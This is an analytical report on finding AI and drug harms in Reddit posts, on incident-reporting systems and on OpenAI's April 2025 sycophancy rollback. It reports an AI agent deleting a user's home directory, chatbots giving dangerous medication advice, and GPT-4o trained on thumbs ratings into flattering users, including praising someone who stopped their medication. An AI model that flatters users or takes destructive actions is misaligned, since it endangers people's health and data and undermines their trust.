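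The team checked each step by hand on 100 posts. The first model found 86% of the posts by people taking the drugs. The second found 97% of the side effects, and 87% of those it listed were correct. The dictionary-based software that Kürzinger and colleagues used found 71% of the medical terms in a sample of forum messages. The tasks differed, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but the newer method needed much less manual work to handle patients' vocabulary.

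Of the 67,008 people, 29,172 mentioned at least one side effect. Nausea was the most common, reported by 37% of this group, as expected from clinical trials. Fatigue came second at 17%, although few trials had found it common enough to list. Nearly 4% described reproductive symptoms, mostly changes in their periods, and smaller numbers described chills or hot flushes. Sehgal and colleagues say that researchers had not previously reported the reproductive symptoms, chills or hot flushes with either drug.

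The study cannot show that the drugs caused the symptoms. Losing weight can itself change a woman's periods, for instance. The study also cannot show how common the symptoms are, because nobody asked the users to list their side effects and people who felt well had less reason to post.

The study by Sehgal and colleagues also doesn't overturn the WEB-RADR result. They did not compare Reddit with a formal database or test their method on known side effects with dates, so they cannot tell whether Reddit gave earlier warning. Their accuracy checks may not apply to the new findings either. A random sample of 100 posts would contain very few about periods or chills, so the model could have misread many such posts without noticeably lowering its overall score.

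Percentages drawn from forum posts can easily mislead. Penn Engineering's announcement of the study, *Penn Researchers Use AI to Surface Unreported GLP-1 Side Effects* (2026), quotes Sehgal as saying that nearly 4% of the Reddit users in the sample reported menstrual irregularities. That 4% is the share who reported reproductive symptoms among users who mentioned a side effect. Among all 67,008 users who said they took the drugs, the share is 1.7% (1,142). Neither percentage measures how common these symptoms are among patients.

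Posts may be most valuable where formal monitoring barely exists. The same research group later studied retatrutide, a drug people buy on the grey market before any regulator has approved it. In *Self-Reported Side Effects Among Reddit Users Taking Unapproved Retatrutide*, Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues (2026) found 13,589 Reddit users who said they were taking it. Chatbot advice is in a similar position because few of its failures are formally recorded.

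### Searching Reddit for AI harms

The largest attempt to get early warning of AI failures from forum posts is *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Several members of the team work at Google, whose Gemini chatbot is among the products Reddit users complain about, and the team used a Gemini model for every stage of the analysis.

They first labelled 124 posts by hand and wrote a prompt describing what counts as a post about an AI harm. They ran it on a sample of posts from all active subreddits in May and June 2026, and chose the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of such posts. After refining the prompt on another 310 hand-labelled posts, they applied it to 5.75 million posts made in these subreddits since January 2025. Gemini kept 574,761 of them, about 10%.

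Gemini then recorded six features of each post, such as who was affected, who had used the AI and how serious the writer thought the harm was. It also summarised each harm in two or three sentences. Two researchers compared 100 of these summaries with the original posts and judged 93 to be factual.

Rowe and colleagues built their categories from the summaries instead of using an existing list of AI risks. Gemini extracted short phrases, such as "API token leaks", and merged similar ones until about 43,000 remained. It sorted the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, then assigned each post to all that applied. The two researchers who checked 129 of these assignments judged 89% correct, although they had initially disagreed about more than a quarter of them. Computing for the whole project cost about $3,500.

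The result covers much more than most people would call harm. "User frustration and dissatisfaction" applies to 45% of the posts, including 99,458 about minor annoyances. Another 40,959 posts express anxiety about AI's effects on jobs or society. That anxiety may be real distress, but it need not involve a faulty answer. Inaccurate output, the category closest to bad advice, accounts for 16% of the posts.

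The taxonomy also contains things that experts had overlooked. For example, no expert list that Rowe and colleagues reviewed included the grief that people feel when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion, although Reddit users had written 8,477 posts about it. When the researchers compared the taxonomy with a well-known MIT list of 24 AI risks, it fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, which were the concentration of power, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems.

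### What changed over 18 months

Rowe and colleagues describe three trends. Complaints about AI agents, which can act on a user's computer, rose steeply in early 2026 as these tools spread. In one case, an agent deleted a user's entire home directory while the user was away. Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI grew steadily, many of them from employees whose managers had made them use it. Posts about losing AI companions came in bursts, notably in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently.

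The bursts show that Reddit users respond quickly. Rowe and colleagues report that the effects were visible in their data within days, and argue that this kind of monitoring could cut the time needed to detect a harm from months to days. But OpenAI already knew that it had withdrawn GPT-4o, so the posts did not reveal a hidden fault. They could still be useful to the company as a sign of how strongly people felt about the withdrawal.

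Early warning is harder to demonstrate. Caster and colleagues had a list of known problems with dates, so they could count how many their method would have caught in time. Rowe and colleagues had no such list, and they ran their analysis in August 2026 on posts from January 2025 to June 2026, so the speed they describe is what a continuous version might achieve.

The way the study chose subreddits may exaggerate the growth in complaints. It selected the communities with the highest share of posts about AI harm at the end of the period, then looked back at their earlier posts. A subreddit where complaints about AI agents began in spring 2026 would be included, while one with many complaints in early 2025 but few later might not be. This method would tend to show complaints rising even if they had stayed level across Reddit as a whole. It is less likely to explain the sudden bursts, which coincide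 with particular events.

### Where the health advice went

The post totals can't be used to tell how many people received harmful medical advice, because none of the 47 subcategories is about health advice. A wrong answer about a drug would probably fall under factual hallucinations (28,238 posts), but that subcategory's definition mentions academic, professional and legal consequences, not medical ones. Another subcategory (5,393 posts) covers severe mental health crises and would include many experiences like those the Human Line Project collected. Some posts about privacy also involve medicine, such as one from a patient who worried about an AI taking notes at their doctor's clinic.

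The choice of subreddits probably contributed to this gap. On House086, the Chinese lymphoma forum, roughly one thread in a thousand mentioned AI. A patient community with so few AI threads would be unlikely to rank among the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of AI complaints, even if some of those threads described serious medical errors.

Rowe and colleagues also excluded comments because their copy of Reddit contained only some of them, so they could not observe peer correction. If a user posted a chatbot's dangerous advice, the dataset would include the post but not the replies telling them to ignore it. It would also omit replies correcting a user who wrongly blamed a chatbot.

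A smaller study, *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), did include comments. It analysed 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between ChatGPT's release and June 2025. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the risks that users described into seven categories from a US government framework, and its choice matched human judgment in 87% of 200 test cases. Users complained most often that a chatbot was unreliable. They also emphasised safety and fairness when discussing GPT, privacy when discussing Gemini and security when discussing Claude.

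This resembles the drug comparison, with chatbots in place of drugs and kinds of complaint in place of side effects. It has the same weakness, because people who use Claude may simply be more interested in security. Li and colleagues had the comments but treated them as further descriptions of risk, and did not examine whether the comments corrected anything. The 51 subreddits they studied were either about AI or large general-interest communities such as r/funny and r/AskReddit, and none was a patient group.

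### How many posts the filter missed

Rowe and colleagues report that their filter had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. Precision is the share of the posts it kept that were about AI harms, and recall is the share of posts about AI harms that it kept. The recall figure does not apply to the whole collection, so it does not show that the filter found nearly all the relevant posts there.

Two researchers checked 100 posts by hand, 50 that the filter had kept and 50 that it had rejected. They found that 35 of the kept posts were about AI harms, compared with one of the rejected posts. The filter had therefore kept 35 of the 36 posts about AI harms in the sample, or 97%.

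In the full collection, the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. One miss among 50 rejected posts therefore represents far more posts than one mistake among 50 kept posts. Scaling each half of the sample up to its true size gives:

- Posts kept: 574,761. At 35 in 50, about 402,300 were about AI harms.
- Posts rejected: 5,754,505 − 574,761 = 5,179,744. At 1 in 50, about 103,600 were about AI harms.
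- Recall: 402,300 ÷ (402,300 + 103,600) = 0.80.

On this estimate the filter missed a fifth of the relevant posts. But the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single missed post. If the researchers had happened to draw a slightly different sample, the answer could have changed a great deal:

| Missed posts among the 50 rejected | Estimated number missed in the full collection | Estimated recall |
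|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 (the actual result) | 103,600 | 80% |
| 2 | 207,200 | 66% |
| 3 | 310,800 | 56% |

Finding one miss among 50 rejected posts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 10.6% for the share of rejected posts that are misses. If precision stays at 0.70, recall could be anywhere from 99% down to 42%. Checking a few thousand rejected posts instead of 50 would narrow the range considerably with modest extra effort.

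The precision figure does not need this adjustment, because it concerns only the posts that the filter kept. It implies that about 172,000 of the 574,761 posts were not about AI harms. Rowe and colleagues accepted some false positives to avoid losing unusual complaints, and expected the sorting stage to remove them. But only 21,629 posts ended up under "Other". Many of the remaining false positives may have gone into the broad user-frustration category, which would make its 45% share even harder to interpret.

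### Why more posts may not mean more harm

Even a perfect filter would only count the posts that report failures. Estimating a failure rate from them would require knowing how many people had asked a similar question, how many of them got a bad answer, how many noticed, and how many of those wrote about it, none of which Reddit provides.

The number of posts can even fall while harm increases. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million health questions a month, and an update makes its mistakes both more frequent and more convincing:

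| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong answers | 10,000 (1%) | 20,000 (2%) |
| Wrong answers that users notice | 1,000 (10%) | 800 (4%) |
| Posts about them | 20 (2%) | 16 (2%) |

These rates are invented, but the difficulty is real, and it is worse for advice than for drugs. Patients can tell that they feel sick even if they don't know why, but someone whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured feels better and so has no reason to post.

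News coverage can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, suppose a story about hair loss prompts reports from 20 more people who take the new drug and had already lost hair. The count rises from 20 of 200 reports to 40 of 220, and the proportional reporting ratio rises from 4 to 7.3, although the drug is no more harmful than before. Coverage of a chatbot's mistake could similarly lead people to search their old conversations and post what they find. Those posts may be accurate and may help an investigator, but their timing reflects the news coverage.

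Complaint rates can also change because people switch products. *AskGLP1* (2026), another analysis of Reddit posts about side effects, found nausea in 38.3% of posts about semaglutide and 29.1% of those about tirzepatide. Tirzepatide's share of the posts rose from 25.4% in 2023 to 63.1% in 2025. If every post concerned just one of the two drugs and each drug's nausea rate stayed the same, the overall share mentioning nausea would still fall from 36.0% to 32.5%. Similarly, a fall in complaints about a chatbot company could mean that its users have moved to a different model, while the old one is still just as unreliable. This is hard to check when posts name only "ChatGPT" and not the model.

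Duplicate posts can create a signal from one person's experience. Suppose a rarely used drug has only 28 reports, one of which mentions hair loss. If that patient posts the same complaint on two more forums, the count becomes 3 of 30, or 10%. The ratio is again 4, three reports mention hair loss, and the chi-squared statistic is about 7, so the drug meets all the conditions for a signal. Li and colleagues removed repeated posts by comparing their text and time of posting. This method would miss someone who retold the story in different words, or ten people discussing the same viral screenshot.

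### Who posts, and whether the posts are real

Reddit's users are younger than the general population, more likely to be male and disproportionately American, which affects the harms that appear there. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared reviews of a cholesterol drug on a patient website with formal reports to the US drug regulator. The average age was 54 in the reviews and 64 in the formal reports. Among reports of muscle pain, the drug's best-known side effect, 2.5% of those on the website were serious, compared with 38.2% of the formal ones.

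Bad health advice is likely to be most dangerous for people who are old, very ill or taking several medicines, and these people are probably underrepresented on Reddit. People who end up in hospital because of the advice are also less able to post about it, though a relative might. A larger sample would not correct this, because posts from mostly healthy young adults would still reveal little about how a chatbot advises an 80-year-old with kidney disease.

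Some posts are fake. People invent stories for attention, companies post disguised advertisements, and chatbots can now write a convincing complaint in seconds. Only six of the 60 drug studies that Golder and colleagues reviewed mentioned trying to exclude bots or spam, and 13 tried to separate personal experiences from other mentions.

The AI studies have the same problem. Rowe and colleagues give an example in which someone praises an AI shopping tool at some length before expressing a slight worry about entering card details. It could equally be a sincere question or an advertisement. Li and colleagues included r/SubSimulatorGPT2, a subreddit where bots write the posts. They required posts to mention a chatbot, which may have removed most of the bot-written ones, but "GPT" was one of the search terms.

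Fabricated posts are a bigger problem for counts than for individual leads. An investigator can follow up one worrying post by putting the same question to the chatbot, as Conason and Drago did with Tessa, but nobody can do this for 28,000 posts.

### Finding a new harm and measuring a known one

Many of these problems matter less if the aim is to discover that a kind of failure exists. One post is enough if it contains evidence that others can check. Maxwell's screenshots were enough to expose Tessa, even though Maxwell was not a typical user. The posts about companion grief show that some people experience it, and the posts about menstrual changes give researchers something specific to measure in a trial. Rowe and colleagues describe their method as a way of scouting for problems that deserve closer study.

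Forum posts are not enough to measure how common a failure is. The 8,477 posts about lost companions do not show whether this grief affects one user in ten or one in 10,000. Finding out would require surveying a representative sample of users. To estimate how often AI gives wrong answers, researchers would need to check a random sample of conversations, not just those that drew complaints.

The method that Rowe and colleagues used is better suited to common complaints than to rare new ones. Gemini built the taxonomy from only the 20,000 most common of about 43,000 phrases. Suppose ten people had posted that a chatbot suggested replacing table salt with bromide. At a recall of 80%, the filter would keep about eight of those posts, but their phrases might well be too rare to influence the taxonomy. The dataset would contain all the information needed for a warning, but the posts would probably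 go unnoticed among the 28,238 about factual hallucinations unless someone searched for bromide.

A search for rare dangers would need a different method, such as ranking posts by how badly someone might be hurt instead of by how many people say the same thing, and passing the worst to a clinician. The 28,238 posts about factual hallucinations are about 52 a day, which a small team could read even without ranking them. The search would also need to cover patient forums, where members are more likely to recognise a medical error, and include the replies, where they would explain it. Using patients' posts would raise questions about consent that a study of software complaints can more easily avoid.

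A test like WEB-RADR's could then show whether the search gives early warning. Researchers would need a list of chatbot failures that later proved real, with the date the company first learned of each one, which only the company has. They could search only the posts written before each date and count the failures they would have found and the false alarms they would have had to investigate. The list would have to include failures that companies discovered privately, because a list drawn from news reports would mostly contain cases that users had already made public.

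## What do incident-reporting systems supply that forums lack?

A cluster of forum posts may alert a company to a fault, but an engineer still has to find it, and one complete report can help more than a hundred vague complaints. Aviation and several other industries have spent decades learning how to get complete reports from people who could easily stay silent.

### What makes a report usable

Suppose someone posts this on a forum for people with bipolar disorder: "Asked ChatGPT if I could take ibuprofen for my back and it said yes. I'm on lithium. Four days later I was shaking and throwing up. Be careful." Lithium is a common treatment for the disorder, and ibuprofen can raise blood lithium to a toxic level. The post is a useful warning to other members, but an engineer at OpenAI could do little with it.

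| What an investigator needs | What the post supplies |
|---|---|
| The exact question and any earlier messages | A paraphrase that leaves out whether the writer mentioned lithium |
| The exact answer | "Yes", without any conditions or warnings that came with it |
| The model, the date and how the person used it | "ChatGPT" |
| The harm | Symptoms, but no blood test or diagnosis |
| Steps to reproduce the answer | None |
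| A way to contact the reporter | A username, if the writer still visits the forum |

The most important missing detail is what the writer asked ChatGPT. If the question mentioned lithium, ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to a clear question. If it didn't, ChatGPT gave an answer that suits many people but failed to ask about other medicines, a different fault that needs a different fix. ChatGPT may also have given a warning about lithium that the writer missed.

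A report that names only "ChatGPT" is too vague because a company may offer many models through many products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted the people who receive the reports. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an app built by another company or a direct connection. Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

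Reproducing a fault can take several attempts. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about a model's answers include how often the bad answer appears. If ChatGPT approved the ibuprofen in one attempt out of ten, an engineer who tried five times would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing the fault and might dismiss a true report.

### Seven design choices

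A better form is only part of a reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares systems along seven dimensions, drawing on nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table applies these dimensions to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects reports from pilots and others, and to a typical patient forum.

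| Dimension | ASRS | Patient forum |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from mistakes | Support and advice, with no goal for AI |
| Who reports, and to whom | Mostly aviation workers, to NASA | Members, to one another |
| Type of incident | Safety | Anything members choose to discuss |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards and near misses | Anything from a doubtful answer to serious harm |
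| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | NASA, temporarily | Often nobody, but the post is visible to all members |
| What happens next | Analysis, alerts and a public database | Replies, if anyone answers |

Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because the two goals require opposite designs. A pilot or company is reluctant to volunteer information to an agency that can fine them for it.

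Good systems also collect reports from everyone likely to know something. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and government agencies all report pesticide harm, because each sees a different part of it. Knowledge about the lithium case would be just as scattered. The patient knows how they felt, a relative may have noticed confusion the patient doesn't remember, a pharmacist could identify the interaction, and OpenAI may have the conversation.

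Most incidents cause no harm, but people can still learn from them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. If a forum member had warned the lithium patient before the first tablet, the wrong answer would have been a near miss. Forums probably contain many near misses, but few people would think to tell the company once the danger has passed.

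### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating in April 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

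A pilot who makes a mistake has good reason to hide it, since the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine them or suspend their licence. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System therefore go to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA will not give the FAA anything that could identify the people involved, and the FAA will not use a report to take action against them. Neither promise covers crimes or accidents, which NASA refers to the authorities with names attached.

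Reporting can even protect pilots when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.
- They sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

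NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Two analysts screen it within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can recognise a danger that the reporter has described badly. If the problem could endanger other flights, they send an anonymised alert to an organisation that can fix it. They also group reports of the same event and select some for detailed analysis.

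An analyst may then phone the reporter to fill in gaps. After the analysis, NASA removes all identifying information and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, which proves they filed it. The coded report goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original. Analysts must ask their questions before NASA returns the name, because afterward nobody can contact the reporter.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts lead to small, practical changes. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway's edge.

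NASA cannot order such changes. It also does not verify reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so the database contains accounts rather than established facts. No one can count the crashes that ASRS has prevented.

The approach does not work everywhere. When the US rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information about their models.

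Patients, unlike pilots, have no licence to lose, so immunity gives them no reason to report. Privacy might matter more to them, because a useful report could reveal a diagnosis, and some members of the lymphoma forum House086 already hid their use of AI from doctors. Patients may also never find out that an AI's answer was wrong, whereas pilots usually know when they have flown too low.

### The case for coordinated flaw disclosure

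AI companies receive reports too, but Longpre and Appel argue that the process is badly organised. They make this argument in their summary of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper they wrote with 32 colleagues. They note that companies cannot find every flaw themselves. A flaw in one system often exists in others, so a report to a single company leaves the rest exposed. Outside researchers may also not report a flaw because the company's terms could prohibit the methods they used to find it.

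Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal for a standard flaw report, which would cover faults whether or not they had caused harm. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed agreed rules. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every company and agency concerned, and could delay publication while they worked on a fix. At present, people tend either to email the developer and hear no more, or to denounce the flaw on social media. Longpre told Stanford HAI that neither ensures a repair.

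The proposal suits researchers better than patients. Someone who asked ChatGPT about ibuprofen in the normal way has little need for legal protection. Delaying publication makes sense if criminals could exploit a flaw, but a wrong answer about lithium can cause harm without being exploited, and keeping the error secret would only mean that more people followed the advice. Wei and Heim similarly note that sharing details of security weaknesses can be risky, while sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning.

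### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI puts part of the proposal into practice. Longpre and colleagues found that the 12 existing reporting systems differed greatly in what they accepted and how much they asked for, with forms ranging from seven to 53 fields. Only three let people report anonymously. Eight had arrangements for sharing reports with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors.

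A patient could easily choose the wrong reporting system. Five of the 12 accept only vulnerabilities or security incidents, so the lithium case would probably be outside their scope. Even experienced AI researchers were often unaware of the reporting options, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

FLARE-AI accepts any kind of flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question stops the report and brings up guidance on contacting the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which fields appear next.

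Six fields are required:

- an identifier for the reporter
- the AI system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kind of harm
- the time

The reporter can fill in up to 30 fields. The form then suggests which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. The recipients' software can read the report, so nobody should have to retype it into another form.

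The steps to reproduce a fault and a reference for finding the conversation in the company's logs are optional. Someone could therefore complete all six required fields about the lithium case without saying whether they had told ChatGPT about the lithium. Allowing such gaps to keep the form short is reasonable if somebody follows up, but a serious weakness otherwise.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the release of FLARE-AI on 1 July, when it was still a demonstration. The system delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them; otherwise it produced a file and a list of suggested recipients. The reporting process is meant to include CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities.

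Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, none of which was a patient group, and only security researchers tried filing real reports, so it is unknown how a frightened patient would cope with the form.

### What news-based databases leave out

Two well-known public collections of AI incidents depend on journalists. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts public submissions and gathers incidents that have appeared in the news. The OECD's monitor automatically searches the web for news stories and then classifies them, as an earlier, longer version of Wei and Heim's paper (2025) explains. The monitor relies less on volunteers, but neither system can find a failure that nobody has written about.

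Journalists choose unusual or serious events to report, and the bromide poisoning was both. Someone who took ibuprofen with lithium on an AI's advice, felt ill for a few days and stopped would be of little interest to a newspaper, even though the same advice might have reached thousands of people.

Suppose 1,000 incidents of bad AI advice caused harm at the rates in the hospital study, so that fewer than ten led to major harm. If journalists covered a tenth of the major-harm incidents and none of the others, the database would contain at most one of the 1,000. A researcher using it to learn how AI advice usually fails would be relying on a very unrepresentative case.

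Wei and Heim write that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, partly because AI companies and governments contribute little. The OECD has designed a reporting framework with 29 fields. Some countries, including the Netherlands, use it to share information internally, but patients cannot submit reports through it.

### What companies must report

A legal duty to report can produce far more reports than voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that medical device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US drug regulator's database, because the law requires them to. AI companies now have some such duties, but these cover few ordinary advice failures.

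The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to notify national authorities of such incidents, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its intended use, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A general chatbot may fall outside this category, particularly if its terms say that it is not for medical use.

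The European Commission originally expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that a revision of the Act has since delayed some of its requirements. The August 2026 date may therefore no longer hold.

Under the Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to certain severe outcomes, including death or serious harm to someone's health. The word "indirectly" matters for advice because the harm always occurs through a person who relies on the answer. A compliance guide by Standard Intelligence gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient after relying on an incorrect AI analysis. By the same reasoning, the lithium case might qualify if the patient had needed intensive care. A few days of shaking and vomiting might not be severe enough, and a wrong answer that a forum member corrected in time would not qualify.

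California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state and provides a way for the public to report them too. As enacted, the term covers events such as loss of control of a model that causes injury or death, and harm from catastrophic risks, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. A wrong answer about lithium would almost certainly not qualify, even if the patient died. China's rules come closer to what a patient needs because they require companies to provide a channel for users to report problems.

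A bill in the US House of Representatives would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database, according to an article on traeai. This could create an official record of ordinary failures without requiring companies to report each one.

Vague definitions let companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that told the US road safety regulator that particular defects did not affect safety. One of them later recalled cars for the same defects. An AI company could similarly argue that a patient's illness was not serious, or that the patient had misunderstood the answer. A legal duty to report also doesn't help if the company never learns of the harm, which could easily happen if the only account is on a forum.

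Patients can also complain directly to a regulator. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. In the United States, people can complain to the Federal Trade Commission, which shares complaints with other law enforcement agencies but does not resolve individual cases. Either agency would look for a breach of the law, such as a misleading claim about what a product can do, but a chatbot can give a harmful answer even if its maker has broken no law.

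Many small complaints together can justify an investigation that none would justify alone. Wei and Heim cite evidence that letting the public report to regulators has made products safer, and suggest that this works best when the regulator can punish companies.

### Joining forms to forums

Forms produce better evidence, but they also put people off. The security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted warned that too many required fields would reduce the number of reports, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. If a form is easier to fill in, however, recipients may have to sort through many minor complaints.

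Forums attract people who would never look for an incident-reporting form. They post because they are frightened or want to warn others, and someone usually replies. They may also post before they know whether the chatbot was wrong. That is the best time to prevent harm, but it is hard at that point to complete a form that asks for the type of flaw.

Following up with people who file reports can recover much of the detail that a short form leaves out, and NASA's analysts do this by phoning pilots. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 forum members have received a dangerous answer. If the reporting form has 30 fields, five members complete it, and four of their reports contain enough detail to reproduce the fault. If the form has six fields, 20 members complete it, but still only four reports contain enough detail. If someone then contacts the other 16 members and half of them supply what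 is missing, the short form yields 12 usable reports instead of four.

People on forums sometimes respond to a personal request, as Etienne Brisson found when he messaged Reddit users before starting the Human Line Project. But he had a similar story in his own family, so a company's request might get fewer responses.

A forum that sends cases to a reporting system would have to include the conversation with the chatbot, along with the medical details that made the answer dangerous. This makes reports harder to anonymize than in aviation. NASA can delete a pilot's name and still describe a confusing runway sign, but deleting "I'm on lithium" would hide what was wrong with the answer. If someone has a rare disease, the medical details might be enough to identify them. Quoting a public post exactly would also let anyone find its author with a search engine. It would be safer to send the chatbot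 conversation without the post, and have a trusted moderator keep the username in case an investigator has questions.

The link would also need to include the replies, especially when members disagree. If House086 had passed on only the claim that a chatbot had misread a patient's report, an engineer would probably have searched for a fault that didn't exist. An investigator can use a pharmacist's objection, or another patient's account of the same problem, to decide where to start, as long as the report presents these as opinions, not findings.

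Patients should decide whether to send a report and who receives it. FLARE-AI allows this by letting people download a report without sending it to anyone, and it keeps no central copy. A forum could offer to prepare a report once the urgent questions are answered, because the lithium patient needs to hear "stop taking the ibuprofen and call your doctor" before anyone asks which version of ChatGPT they used. Members who decline should get the same help, or people may stop mentioning chatbots.

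## What have AI companies done with users' complaints?

The fullest public account of a company's response to complaints concerns GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. That month OpenAI released an update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. User ratings had contributed to the problem, which complaints then helped expose.

### How thumbs-up ratings entered training

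*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI updates its models. OpenAI first trains a model to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

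This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose, for example, that someone tells ChatGPT they have stopped taking their medication. One possible answer urges them to call their doctor, and another praises their courage. Each signal scores both answers from 0 to 1, and each answer's final score is a weighted average of its scores.

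| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Final score if thumbs count for 20% | Final score if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Call your doctor" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Praise | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training favours the cautious answer at a weight of 20% and the praise at 40%, even though neither signal's scores for the answers have changed. OpenAI did not disclose the weights it actually used, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

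### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use prepared questions to measure skills such as maths, coding and conversation. It also ran safety tests, which mostly covered what a malicious user could do but included questions about health and suicide. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But the test relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just used in training,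 so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on it.

An average rating can also hide rare but dangerous answers. Suppose users rate 10,000 answers, of which 100 are about risky decisions such as stopping a medicine, and the old version gets a thumbs-up for 80% of both kinds. An update raises that to 83% for the ordinary answers, but its answers about risky decisions are so bad that none get a thumbs-up. Overall approval still rises to 82.2%. In practice, it might rise further, because someone who has decided to stop a medicine may like an answer that agrees with them.

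Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new version before release, sensed that this one was slightly off. OpenAI says that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI released the update because the users in the test had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

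### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Weekend | OpenAI monitors usage and feedback while users post examples online |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, ChatGPT's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
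| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

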